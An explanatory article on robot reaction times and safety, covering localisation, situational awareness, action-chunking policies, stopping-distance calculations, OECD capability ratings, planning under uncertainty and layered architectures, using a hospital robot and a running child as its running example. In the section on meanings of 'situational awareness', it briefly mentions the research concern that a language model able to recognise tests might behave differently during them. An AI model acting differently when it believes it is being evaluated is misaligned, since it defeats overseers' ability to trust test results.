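# Why robots struggle to track a changing world and act in time, and what this means for safety

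## Localisation, situational awareness and action selection

A mobile robot is a machine that moves through its surroundings under its own control, on wheels, legs or rotors. Hospitals and warehouses use them to carry things, and driverless cars are mobile robots too. Many can work out their own position to within a few centimetres and move with considerable skill, but when a person or object nearby moves unexpectedly, they often respond late, respond wrongly or just stop. People often complain about this gap, but its size and causes are less settled than the complaints suggest.

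Suppose a hospital robot is carrying a tray of cups down a corridor. It drives at walking pace, stays clear of the walls, keeps the tray level where the floor covering changes, and grips it firmly without cracking it. Then a child runs out of an open door ahead on the left.

The robot can still locate itself on its map of the corridor, keep its balance and hold the tray level as easily as before. But now its sensors also have to detect the child, and its software has to recognise the shape as a person, who can change direction and whom the robot must not hit. The software has to forecast where the child will be in a second or so, then choose whether to brake gently, brake hard and drop the cups, steer to the right, or carry on because the child will be across in time. The robot keeps rolling towards the doorway while it does all this. If any of these steps goes wrong, the robot can hit the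 child even though it knows its own position accurately.

### Where the robot is

Localisation means estimating the robot's position and orientation, together called its pose. On a flat floor the pose is three numbers, two for position and one for heading, and a drone needs six.

No single sensor provides these numbers reliably. *From SLAM to Situational Awareness* (Bavle, Sanchez-Lopez and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the software and sensors of mobile robots, lists the weaknesses of each. Wheel encoders, which count turns of the wheels, accumulate error whenever a wheel slips. Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, drift. Satellite positioning becomes unreliable among obstructions. So the robot combines several sources, usually with some form of Bayes filter, which alternates between two steps. First, the filter moves the last estimate of the pose forward by the distance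 the wheel encoders measured and widens the uncertainty a little. Then it compares new sensor readings, such as distances to walls, with the map and gives more weight to the poses that fit those readings. Repeating these steps many times a second keeps the error small even though every sensor is mediocre.

Written out, the filter computes

p(xₜ | z₁…zₜ, u₁…uₜ, m)

where xₜ is the pose at time t, the z's are the sensor readings so far, the u's are the robot's own movements so far, and m is the map. If the robot has no map, it must build one while it estimates its position in it. This is simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM, and here the map moves to the other side of the bar:

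p(xₜ, m | z₁…zₜ, u₁…uₜ)

In its ordinary form, simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) estimates the robot's pose at each moment but builds a map with no time index, because it assumes that the world stays still while the robot moves through it. It therefore treats a running child mostly as a disturbance to filter out.

### What is around the robot, and what will happen next

The second ability is situational awareness. The term comes from the study of people, especially pilots. In the 1990s the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined it as perceiving the elements of one's surroundings within a given space and time, understanding what they mean, and predicting their state in the near future. Most later work uses this definition. Bavle and colleagues applied it to mobile robots because, in their view, robotics had studied the pieces separately (sensing, state estimation, SLAM, image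 recognition) and had hardly considered the whole.

In their version, perception covers readings of the surroundings, such as light and distance, and of the robot's own state, such as speed and temperature. It also covers the processing that makes raw signals usable. This stage matters in the corridor because sensors differ in what they register about motion. A single camera image shows where the child is but contains at most hints of where she is going, so the software has to compare images to work out her speed. Radar can measure an object's speed as well as its distance. An event camera, a newer type, registers only changes in brightness, which avoids the motion blur that ordinary cameras produce when things move quickly. A robot may therefore fail to use information it has about the child's motion, or its sensors may never have captured that information.

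Bavle and colleagues distinguish between direct and accumulated comprehension. Direct comprehension uses only sensor data from a single instant, for example to recognise that a shape is a child and that she is in front of a door frame. Accumulated comprehension also uses information the robot has stored from earlier. With good accumulated comprehension, the robot might have registered that the door leads to a playroom and that people often come out of it, and slowed down before the child came into view.

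Projection means forecasting the robot's own future states as well as everyone else's, since the two affect each other. For example, a child who sees a robot coming may stop, dodge or run faster. On this account, better comprehension leads to better projection. A robot that recognises "small person, running" can make a much more useful forecast than one that registers only "obstacle, half a metre wide".

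Bavle and colleagues judge essential aspects of situational awareness to be still immature, because the available algorithms perform well only in specific environments. They reviewed the literature and did not test robots themselves, so their survey is better evidence of what researchers have worked on than of how often robots fail. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) sound more confident in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook based on a Stanford University course, where they describe many of the fundamental principles of robot perception, planning and decision-making as well established. Both judgements can be right, because a robot can use a well-established principle, such as the Bayes filter, and still predict a running child's movements poorly.

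Action selection is choosing what to do next from the available actions, within the time the situation allows. Good situational awareness does not guarantee it, so it needs a separate term. For example, a robot may forecast a child's path correctly but finish the calculation too late to brake. Another may brake immediately but unnecessarily because a curtain moved in a draught.

If the robot runs into the child, several different faults could be responsible. Its computer may have taken too long, since every fraction of a second of delay leaves less distance in which to stop. The software may have detected the child in several images in a row but never used the difference between them, and so treated her as if she were standing still in the doorway. Or it may have measured her motion well but predicted badly, for example by assuming that she would run straight across when in fact she turned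 round. These faults need different repairs. A faster processor helps a lot with the first, but on its own it does not fix a policy that ignores motion or correct a wrong forecast.

Two other uses of "situational awareness" cause confusion. People who study remote control use it for the human operator's grasp of what a distant robot is doing and of its surroundings. An operator who watches through one narrow camera may have poor awareness even if the robot's own software has detected every obstacle. In AI safety, the phrase usually means a language model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, particularly whether someone is training it, testing it or using it for real work. Researchers worry about this because a model that can recognise a test might behave differently during one. This knowledge doesn't directly help a robot in the corridor, since a model could be very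 good at recognising tests and still be useless at forecasting where a child will be in a second's time. From here on, the term has Endsley's meaning, applied to the robot.

### The control loop

Robots connect all these abilities in a loop that Gammelli and colleagues describe as See-Think-Act. The robot processes its sensor signals, merges them over time into an estimate of its own state and its surroundings, chooses a behaviour, turns that into a movement its body can carry out, and executes it with constant small corrections. The movement changes what the sensors register next, and the cycle starts again.

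In practice hardly anyone builds this as a single loop. The parts run side by side at their own speeds, and each uses the latest output it can get from the others. The textbook's example is a drone with four rotors, and its approximate figures, in hertz (cycles per second), are these:

| Part of the drone | Rate | Time between updates |
|---|---|---|
| Inertial sensors | up to 1000 Hz | 1 millisecond |
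| Flight controller | 200 Hz | 5 milliseconds |
| Object detection and tracking | 30 Hz | 33 milliseconds |
| Trajectory planner | 10 Hz | 100 milliseconds |
| 3D map | 2 Hz | 500 milliseconds |

The flight controller corrects the drone's tilt 200 times a second, while the map updates twice a second. This difference is sensible, because the drone would fall if it corrected its tilt only twice a second, and walls do not need checking 200 times a second. The drone detects and tracks moving obstacles 30 times a second, but it can only steer around them when the planner next produces a path.

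A robot with arms has similar layers. Its joint controllers typically run at several hundred to a thousand cycles per second. The policy, the program that maps observations to actions, may run from a few times to some tens of times per second. If the robot also uses a language model to reason about its task (for example, to work out that delivering the tray to room 12 means first going round a trolley), each round of reasoning can take a second or more. The speeds vary a lot between robots, but the joint controllers are almost always the fastest layer and the language model the slowest.

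This largely explains the mixture of skill and clumsiness. If someone nudges the tray, the joint controllers correct for it within milliseconds, without needing any information about who nudged it. But the child doesn't touch anything, so the fast layers will keep executing the old plan with great precision until one of the slower layers detects her and changes it.

### Policies that predict several actions at once

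Engineers wrote or trained each part of the drone's system separately, and they can inspect what passes between the parts. Many newer robots use a single trained network for most of the path from camera to motor. The most common kind is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. Its developers start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on a very large number of images and texts, and train it further on recordings of robots at work until it can turn camera images and an instruction ("put the cup on the tray") into robot actions. A more recent relative, the world-action model, starts from a network that predicts video. Its developers hope that a network that can predict how a scene will continue is a better basis for acting in it.

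Gammelli and colleagues point out that such end-to-end systems blur the boundaries between seeing, thinking and acting but still have to do all three. This can make failures harder to diagnose. An engineer can look up what speed the drone's tracker assigned to an obstacle and where its planner expected the obstacle to be, but a VLA may have no separate forecast to look up. If the robot reaches for where the cup was a moment ago, its developers can see that it failed, but they need further experiments to find out whether the network was slow, ignored the cup's motion or misjudged it.

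These networks are also large, which increases their inference latency, the time a model takes to turn one observation into actions. The motors need commands much more often than a large model can produce them, so most current VLAs predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, from a single observation. The robot then executes the chunk while the joint controllers keep each movement accurate.

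There are two common ways to get from one chunk to the next. With synchronous inference, the robot finishes its chunk (or a preset part of it), takes a new image, and waits for the model to compute the next chunk before moving again. With asynchronous inference, the model computes the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one. This removes the pauses, but by the time the new chunk is ready, the image it was based on is out of date because the robot has moved and its surroundings have changed.

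Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that the model takes 0.2 seconds to run, each chunk lasts one second, and the child appears 0.05 seconds after the robot takes an image.

With synchronous inference, the first chunk is available at 0.2 seconds and runs until 1.2. The robot then takes its next image, the first with the child in it, and the new chunk starts at 1.4. The robot first moves in response to her 1.35 seconds after she appears, although the inference latency is only 0.2 seconds throughout. This delay between an event and the first robot movement that takes account of it is called the reaction time.

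If the same model instead runs continuously on the same computer, starting on a new image every 0.2 seconds, and each new chunk replaces what remains of the old one, the reaction time drops to 0.35 seconds. The child is in the image taken at 0.2 seconds, and the new chunk is ready at 0.4. (Real robots add delays for the camera, communication and motors.) A buyer can therefore learn rather little about how soon a robot will react from the latency its manufacturer quotes. Reacting sooner also does not ensure that the robot reacts well. If the policy takes in only the latest image, as many do, it has the child's position at 0.2 seconds but no measurement of her speed.

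Robots that share a floor with people usually have a simpler safety system alongside the policy. It can trigger a protective stop, which automatically halts the robot when a person or an obstacle comes too close. This system does not have to predict what children will do, but it must stop the robot early enough.

### The OECD's ratings

Roboticists have said for decades that robots do best where little changes. The best-known recent statement of this comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. In June 2025 it published ratings of AI in nine areas of human ability, on scales from 1 (problems solved long ago) to 5 (everything a human can do in that area).

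The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* places robotic intelligence, the combination of perception, movement and decision-making in one machine, at level 2. Robots at this level work in "partially known, mostly static, semi-structured environments". Manipulation, the handling of objects, is also at level 2, where robots can handle a variety of shapes in controlled settings and "perform tasks without time constraints". Vision is rated at level 3.

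On the OECD's manipulation scale, level 2 robots "struggle under rapid response or unexpected changes". Level 3 introduces moderate time limits and level 4 stringent ones, but only at level 5 do robots work under strict time pressure as well as a skilled person. On the robotic intelligence scale, level 3 robots can deal with dynamic changes, but the examples are changes in lighting and weather and unknown types of object, rather than sudden movement. Robots that adjust their behaviour to changing surroundings appear at level 4. Medical transport robots are among the typical examples of level 2.

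Different specialists wrote the rating scales, using different kinds of evidence, so a 3 on one may be harder to reach than a 3 on another. The 3 for vision and the 2s for the rest therefore don't show that robots see well enough and fail at what comes after.

The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes how the ratings were made. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales over five years, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The group used formal tests where they existed, and otherwise relied on competitions, analyses of individual systems and its own judgement. Robotics required a lot of judgement. For manipulation, the researcher who wrote the scale found 11 benchmark tasks, including some at the lower levels, but no benchmark that covered levels 4 or 5 comprehensively. For robotic intelligence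 there were few benchmarks of any kind, so the four researchers who wrote that scale reached a consensus view through a literature review, workshops and interviews. Roboticists and OECD staff held one such discussion at the *Special Meeting on Assessment of Robotics Capabilities* (2023), a morning of talks and group work at a large robotics conference in London, where they set out to refine a proposed set of measures. Three of the four researchers helped to organise it.

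This sort of judgement is valuable because people who build robots know about failures that never appear in papers or promotional videos. A group of them is fairly well placed to say whether a system works reliably or has only worked once. They had to apply that standard here, since a system must show most aspects of a level "consistently and reliably" to be rated at that level. Elsewhere in the same publication, the requirement is all aspects, which is much stricter. The OECD concedes that many researchers may disagree with its ratings.

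The OECD's rating of 2 for robotic intelligence combines six dimensions, including task complexity, social interaction and ethical issues. A robot that reacts quickly can still miss level 3 because it cannot carry out a task of several steps. The OECD gave this rating because robots could not reliably perform multi-step tasks or collaborate with humans. Nobody measured reaction times for the rating or compared the same robot in still and moving scenes. The rating could therefore reflect slow computation, failure to use motion information, poor prediction, or shortcomings largely unrelated to these.

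The choice of machines also matters. The OECD names autonomous delivery robots and industrial automation as the most advanced robotic systems, and a robotic arm in a tightly controlled factory as a typical manipulation system. The list omits Waymo's driverless taxis, which were already carrying paying passengers through traffic in several American cities, although "high-performance autonomous driving in diverse and dynamic environments" is one of the typical tasks at level 5. A taxi confined to certain cities arguably falls well short of level 5, but it is harder to argue that city traffic is mostly static.

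The ratings describe the state of the art in November 2024, before most of the published work on VLAs. *From PISA to AI*, an OECD post that introduced the indicators, promised an update to the scales in early 2026. *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, a later notice on the European Commission's Futurium platform, gave keeping them current as one of two priorities for that year. In July 2026 the OECD was still presenting the indicators as a beta version, with the first full version to come. It had already used them in *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026), a working paper that compares AI capabilities with the requirements of occupations. No newer rating for robots seems to have appeared, so "mostly static" and "without time constraints" remain judgements about the machines of late 2024.

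## Theory: how much time a robot has and what a delay costs

A robot that has to stop for an obstacle needs room to react and room to brake. Let v be its speed, τ its reaction time and a the rate at which its brakes slow it down. Until it reacts it carries on at v, so it covers v·τ. Braking then takes v/a seconds. Its speed falls steadily from v to zero in that time, so it averages v/2 and covers v²/(2a). Altogether:

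stopping distance = v·τ + v²/(2a)

Suppose the hospital robot drives at 1.5 metres per second and can brake at 1.5 m/s² without the cups sliding off the tray. It needs 0.75 metres to brake to a stop. A reaction time of 0.2 seconds adds 0.3 metres, and one of 1.2 seconds adds 1.8 metres. If the child runs out and stops 2 metres in front of the robot, it stops almost a metre short of her with the shorter reaction time. With the longer one, it starts braking only 20 centimetres away and hits her at about 1.3 metres per second, close to its full speed.

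The distance a machine travels before it starts braking grows in proportion to its speed, while its braking distance grows with the square of its speed. Delay therefore accounts for a larger share of the total stopping distance at low speeds. The two distances are equal at a reaction time of half a second for the hospital robot, and about one second for a car braking hard from 50 km/h.

### Driving more slowly, and obstacles that move

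The formula also works in reverse. If a robot can reliably detect obstacles only within a distance R, the highest speed from which it can still stop in time is

v = √(a²τ² + 2aR) − aτ

With R at 2 metres, the hospital robot can drive at up to 2.2 metres per second if it reacts in 0.2 seconds, but only 1.2 metres per second if it takes 1.2 seconds to react. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies the same reasoning to aircraft that land vertically. The aircraft's speed limit allows for an obstacle just beyond the range of guaranteed detection, and time spent computing leaves less distance for stopping.

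A robot that computes slowly can compensate by moving slowly. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), the robot uses a vision-language model that takes about 3 seconds to judge which parts of a scene are dangerous. Its developers limited it to 0.35 metres per second, so it can observe an obstacle 4 metres away about three times before reaching it. Few hospitals would want a delivery robot that slow, but a robot can instead slow down only where people are likely to appear. *Speed Maps* (2021) describes a corridor test with a person standing hidden just round a corner. A robot with a fixed limit of 1 metre per second passed very close to the person. With a map that allowed 1.5 metres per second in the open and much less near the corner, the robot detected the person earlier, left more space and still arrived about a second sooner.

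If the obstacle moves too, the robot needs more room. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, worked out how much more and checked the result with a theorem prover, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They assumed only that the obstacle never exceeds some speed V. In the worst case, it heads straight for the robot throughout the robot's reaction time τ and braking time v/a, which adds V·(τ + v/a). For a child running at 2 metres per second, the hospital robot would need about 3.5 metres with the short reaction time and 7 with the long one. Safety standards for robots use similar terms to calculate separation distances.

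Their proof also covers a robot that is speeding up when the obstacle appears. If the hospital robot is accelerating at 1 m/s² and takes 1.2 seconds to react, it needs almost 5 metres to stop instead of 2.55, even for a stationary obstacle. The proof guarantees only that the robot is standing still if a collision happens, so a child can still run into it. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a stricter version, in which the robot leaves the other party enough room to stop. Both proofs hold only if the robot behaves as the model assumes, which includes detecting the obstacle.

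Cutting the delay has diminishing returns, especially for a robot that dodges instead of stopping. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) considers a small drone that needs only 15 milliseconds to detect an obstacle and start to respond. At short range, this delay matters less than the time the drone takes to move out of the way, which is 2√(d/a), where d is the clearance it needs and a is now its sideways acceleration. By this formula, the hospital robot would take 1.5 seconds to move 0.6 metres aside at a gentle 1 m/s². A 0.2-second delay would add about an eighth to that time, and a 1.2-second delay would add more than three quarters.

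### The reaction time of a policy that predicts action chunks

The two reaction times in these examples come from running the same policy in two ways. Suppose the policy takes L seconds to compute each action chunk, and the robot executes K actions from the chunk, each lasting Δt. In the worst case, the child appears just after the camera takes an image, so the model is computing a chunk based on an image without her.

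With synchronous inference, the robot waits for that chunk (L), executes it (KΔt), takes a new image and waits for the model again (L). It first responds to her after

KΔt + 2L

If the model runs continuously and each new chunk replaces the rest of the old one, the child is in the next image the model receives. The robot only has to wait for the current computation and the next one, a total of 2L. *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) derives both expressions.

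Let the robot execute 50 actions of 20 milliseconds each, with an inference latency of 0.1 seconds:

| | Synchronous | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case reaction time | 1.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Distance travelled meanwhile at 1.5 m/s | 1.8 m | 0.3 m |
| Total stopping distance | 2.55 m | 1.05 m |

The robot covers 1.8 metres only if its wheels keep turning while the model computes. If it stood still whenever it waited, it would cover 1.5 metres.

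A child can appear at any point between camera images, so the worst case is rare. *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the reaction time as random and spread evenly between its shortest and longest values. The synchronous robot's reaction time then ranges from 0.1 to 1.2 seconds and averages 0.65 seconds, while the continuous robot's averages 0.15 seconds.

Their analysis also shows that asynchronous inference alone shortens reaction time only slightly. If a robot computes its next chunk while it moves but still executes 50 actions before switching, it looks at the scene once a second. Its average reaction time is then 0.6 seconds, only 0.05 seconds shorter than the synchronous robot's. Nearly all the gain in reaction time comes from looking more often. Developers hesitate to replace chunks as fast as the hardware allows because frequent switching can make the movements jerky, and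 several groups have looked for ways to avoid this.

Latencies vary a lot between models and computers. Tang and colleagues measured 23 milliseconds for π0.5, a widely used VLA, on an Nvidia H100, a processor for data centres. With half-second chunks, their formulas give worst-case reaction times of 546 milliseconds for synchronous inference and 46 milliseconds for continuous inference. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) cites a team that optimised OpenVLA, an older and larger model, for speed and still got no lower than 321 milliseconds on a data-centre processor. Even with continuous inference, OpenVLA could take 0.64 seconds to react, during which the hospital robot would roll almost a metre. Continuous inference removes most of π0.5's delay because the chunk causes most of it, but OpenVLA also needs a faster computer or a smaller network.

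### Why projection offsets delay

A late response does less harm if the robot has forecast the scene at the moment it acts. Suppose the child is running at 1 metre per second when the camera takes its image, and is accelerating at 3 m/s². A robot that treats her as standing still misjudges her position by 26 centimetres after 0.2 seconds and by almost 3.4 metres after 1.2 seconds.

If the robot has measured the child's speed, it can assume that she will keep moving at that speed. This projection leaves out only her acceleration, so the error is ½aτ², where a is her acceleration and τ is the delay. After 0.2 seconds the error is 6 centimetres, which is small compared with the width of a child. After 1.2 seconds it is 2.2 metres, more than the width of many corridors. A delay six times as long makes the error 36 times as large, because the error grows with the square of the delay.

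So slow computation, failure to use motion and poor prediction make each other worse. A robot that reacts quickly needs only a crude forecast, but a slow one needs a good forecast, which may be impossible because the child may not have decided where to run.

Even a robot with no inference latency would need projection. The hospital robot takes a second to brake, so when it decides whether to brake, it has to consider where the child will be a second later. Constant-velocity projection can be wrong by 1.5 metres by then. The robot can correct its forecast as new images arrive, but the distance it has already covered is no longer available for braking.

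The robot can predict its own movement much more easily than the child's, because it has a record of the commands it has already sent to its motors. Tang and colleagues use those commands to calculate where the robot will be when the next chunk begins.

### Human reaction times

People are slow by these standards, taking about 0.2 to 0.25 seconds to press a button when a light comes on. Choosing between several buttons takes longer, and the psychologist William Edmund Hick found in 1952 that the time grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of choices.

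A driver surprised by something entering the road takes longer to react than the synchronous hospital robot does in its worst case. *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000), a review of braking studies by the psychologist Marc Green, puts the time from signal to brake pedal at 0.7 to 0.75 seconds for drivers who expect the signal. It rises to about 1.25 seconds for common but unexpected signals, such as the brake lights of the car in front, and to about 1.5 seconds when something suddenly enters the road. The comparison is somewhat generous to the robot, because the driver's time includes moving a foot to the pedal, while the robot's leaves out the delays of its camera and motors. Even so, surprised drivers cope better with children in the road than that robot does with children in the corridor, so reaction time can't explain everything.

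People do reasonably well because they begin to act before the event. A driver who notices a ball rolling into the road may slow down before any child appears. Green's figures suggest that drivers react about 0.8 seconds sooner to an expected signal than to a surprise. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 11 metres in that time.

People also don't have to finish a one-second sequence of movements before they can respond to something new. If someone bumps a waiter's arm, reflexes in his muscles and spinal cord begin to correct the arm's position within about 50 milliseconds, before he has consciously decided anything. Most people in the corridor will also get out of his way when they see his full tray.

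People are still unreliable. They get tired and look at their phones, and anticipation doesn't help when something truly unexpected happens. A robot with a good forecast and a 0.2-second reaction time should be able to do better. Making that forecast and choosing how to act on it are harder than reacting quickly.

### Choosing under uncertainty

The standard mathematical description of this choice is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Partially observable" means that the robot's sensors don't reveal everything that matters, such as where the child intends to go. Kurniawati (2021), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, defines it by six components:

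- a set of states S: here, the positions and speeds of robot and child, and whether she means to cross or to stop;
- a set of actions A, such as carrying on or braking;
- a set of observations O that the sensors may deliver;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′;
- an observation function Z(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o in the new state;
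- a reward function R(s, a), which is negative for collisions and spilt tea.

Since the robot never has the exact state, it works with a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state. After each action and observation it updates the belief:

b′(s′) ∝ Z(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

This is the Bayes filter that robots use for localisation, now applied to the child as well. The value of a belief is the total reward that the robot can expect if it chooses as well as possible from then on:

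V(b) = maxₐ [ R(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

R(b, a) is the immediate reward the robot expects, averaged over its belief, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The second part accounts for everything the robot might observe next and how it would respond.

An example with invented penalties shows why that part matters. Suppose the robot believes that the child will stop in its path with probability 0.1 and run clear otherwise. The penalty is 1000 points for hitting her, 20 for braking hard, because the cups fall, and 2 for braking gently. Carrying on has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 1000 = 100, and braking hard immediately has a penalty of 20. But the robot can also brake gently, look again, and brake hard only if she has stopped. If the next image shows whether she has stopped while there is still time to brake hard, the expected penalty is 2 + 0.1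 × 20 = 4.

If a child appears 2 metres ahead of a robot and the robot rolls 1.8 metres before it first responds, the delay leaves it no time for a second look.

### How hard it is to find the best choice

The number of possible plans grows extremely fast with the number of decisions, because a plan has to specify what the robot will do after every sequence of observations. With four actions and three possible observations, there are 256 plans for two decisions, 67 million for three, and about 7 × 10⁷² for five, which is too many for any computer to list.

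When the states are fully visible, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed that when the states are only partially observed and the number of steps is limited, the problem is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Most computer scientists expect that no polynomial-time algorithm for it exists.

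*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a nearly optimal policy for every POMDP, unless widely held assumptions about computing are false. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains that if the process may go on forever, no algorithm of any speed can solve every case.

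These results rule out a fast method that is nearly optimal on every problem. As Lusena and colleagues point out, a fast algorithm may still find good policies for many particular problems, and a corridor with one child in it may well be an easy case. The results therefore do not explain why a particular robot failed to brake.

Kurniawati describes how planning became more practical once researchers gave up on exact solutions. Most early benchmark problems had fewer than 30 states, and the best algorithms took hours to solve them. In the early 2000s, a method that considered only a sample of beliefs found a good policy for a problem with 870 states, although it took about 50 hours. A robot that computes its policy beforehand like this has little left to compute when the child appears. Training a VLA likewise does most of the computation in advance, but the robot may then meet a situation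 it wasn't prepared for.

### When to stop thinking

Online planners compute while the robot is working. Most use anytime algorithms, which can stop at any moment and return the best answer so far, and tend to give better answers the longer they run. *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery* (2026) describes such a planner for a robot that has to intercept a moving target in a crowd. The planner samples ways the people nearby might move, simulates the robot's possible actions in each case, and builds a tree of the results. When time runs out, the robot takes whichever first action has the highest estimated value.

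In principle, a robot should keep computing only as long as it expects the improvement in its choice to outweigh the harm from the delay. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea in *Do the Right Thing* (1991). The hospital robot travels 15 centimetres for every further 0.1 seconds it computes. If it could stop with 95 centimetres to spare, it can compute for another 0.6 seconds before even a very good plan would come too late. It can also brake gently while it computes, which gives it more time.

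The benefits of further computation can shrink quickly. *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026) simulates a car that passes pedestrians who may or may not cross. Its planner prepares several branches, each for a different guess about who will cross. With 80 pedestrians per kilometre, 1 per cent of whom crossed, going from a single guess to two branches helped much more than going from two branches to five. The second step doubled the planning time from 10 to 20 milliseconds and lowered the penalty score for the drive by only about an eighth.

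Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Vec-QMDP*, found a similar plateau in a driving simulator. Their planner compares nine manoeuvres across 64 sampled futures. They rearranged its calculations so an ordinary processor could do many at once. Its driving score stopped improving at about 14 milliseconds per decision, although they allowed it up to 100. Two earlier POMDP planners took 259 and 503 milliseconds and scored slightly lower. At 50 km/h, a car travels 20 centimetres in 14 milliseconds and 7 metres in 503 milliseconds.

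This is good evidence that planning under uncertainty no longer has to be slow, at least with a few manoeuvres to choose from. It is weaker evidence about how quickly a whole robot can act, because the simulator supplied the positions and speeds of other road users, so the planner never had to detect them. The total time was 65 milliseconds, including the time a separate network took to forecast their paths. Jin and colleagues ran the tests on a server processor and expect a car's computer to be about half as fast.

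They also had to simplify their planner, which assumes that all uncertainty disappears after its first manoeuvre. It therefore cannot work out when it is worth moving just to see better. A hospital robot with this planner would not edge out from behind a trolley just to check for children. More time to search would not correct the forecasts that the planner receives, either.

### Brooks and the case for reflexes

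In the 1980s planning was so slow that some roboticists wanted to do without it. Robots of the time sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, planned in the model and only then moved. The Stanford Cart, a camera-carrying robot that Hans Moravec programmed in the 1970s, needed 10 to 15 minutes of computing for every metre, so outdoors the shadows had moved by the time it took its next pictures.

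In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986), Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed an alternative called the subsumption architecture, in which layers of control act without waiting for a central model of the world. Each layer connects sensors directly to motors and produces a complete behaviour. The lowest layer keeps the robot from bumping into things, the next makes it wander, and a third sends it towards distant places. A higher layer can override signals in a lower one, but the lower one keeps running and takes over again if the higher one fails.

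Brooks argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and the robot only has to sense it often enough. His robots gave the argument some support. One of them, Allen, could stand in the middle of a room and move away when people approached, without hitting anything.

If the lowest layer of such a robot reacts in 0.05 seconds, the robot rolls less than 8 centimetres before it responds to the child. But if that layer's rule is to turn away from the nearest obstacle, the robot will swerve right, away from the child on its left and into her path. It reacts in time but makes the wrong move because it didn't predict where she was running.

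The planners replied that many tasks depend on things the robot cannot currently sense. In *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991), the philosopher David Kirsh argued that reflexes may be enough for an insect's activities, but that much of what people do requires reasoning about absent objects and future events. In the corridor, the robot's sensors cannot show that a closed door leads to a playroom. The robot needs some stored model to slow down before the door opens, and to work out that the best way past a running child is often behind her.

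But if a pure planner takes 1.2 seconds to find the gap behind the child, the gap may have closed by then. Faster computers have considerably weakened this part of Brooks's case, as the 14-millisecond driving planner shows. His other objection, that a robot's model of the world is often wrong, remains stronger.

### Layered architectures

By the early 1990s several groups had combined the two approaches. Erann Gat, who built one such system, described the common pattern in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998). A fast controller links sensors to motors and keeps almost no record of the past. A sequencer in the middle records what the robot has done and selects the next behaviour. A deliberator handles the slow planning while the other two layers keep running. Most of today's robots have some version of this arrangement, although the middle layer may now be a trained policy.

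With such layers, the hospital robot can respond both quickly and well. When something enters the space ahead, the fast layer begins to brake gently within 0.05 seconds, which does little harm if it turns out to be a mistake. Meanwhile, the slower layers identify the shape as a child, project her path and decide whether to stop completely or pass behind her. If they have not finished by the time she is too close, the safety system triggers a protective stop, which makes the cups fall.

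The arrangement depends on a first response that is nearly always harmless. Slowing down is usually harmless for a wheeled robot in a corridor, but less so for a car with a lorry close behind it, and a two-legged robot that freezes in mid-step may fall on the child. The fast layer also has to act before the shape has been identified, so its designers must choose how readily it brakes. Braking for everything that moves would make the robot stop often for things like curtains and deliver its tea late, but waiting for more certainty uses up some of the time the layer was meant to save.

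## Mapping and prediction research: why a robot's own position is the easier problem

The slower layers of a robot can choose well only if its perception software supplies the positions, speeds and likely paths of the people around it. Much of that software grew out of research on localisation and SLAM, whose methods became very accurate by relying on things that stay still.

### Landmarks that stay put

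A camera-based SLAM system picks out distinctive points in each image, such as the corner of a door frame, and uses them as landmarks. Each sighting is slightly wrong, but averaging many sightings cancels most of the error. If the robot measures its distance to the door frame 100 times, with independent errors of about 10 centimetres, the average is off by about 1 centimetre, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements.

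Cadena, Carlone and colleagues (2016), in *Past, Present, and Future of Simultaneous Localization And Mapping*, describe how modern systems do this for all landmarks at once. They look for the robot poses and landmark positions, together called X, that minimise

Σₖ ‖hₖ(X) − zₖ‖²

where zₖ is the k-th measurement and hₖ(X) is what the sensor should have measured if X were correct. (More reliable measurements get more weight.) When the robot returns to a place it mapped earlier, the old landmarks also let it correct the drift that has built up since.

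All this depends on the assumption that landmarks don't move while the robot maps them, which Cadena and colleagues call the static world assumption. Where it holds, the results are very good. Their 2016 survey considered the problem largely solved for a robot with wheel encoders and a laser scanner that has to map a building's floor plan to within 10 centimetres. It also warned that highly dynamic surroundings could easily make SLAM fail.

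Moving points are harder to map than stationary ones because each sighting adds new unknowns. A stationary landmark's position has three unknown coordinates. If a depth camera, which measures distance as well as colour, sees the landmark 50 times, it delivers 150 numbers. Three are needed to locate the landmark, and the other 147 help work out where the robot was. But a point on a running child's jumper is in a different place each time, so 50 sightings add 150 unknowns and leave no spare measurements to help locate the robot. The robot has to assume something about how the child moves, for example that her speed hardly changes from one image to the next, and the assumption fails when she stops or turns.

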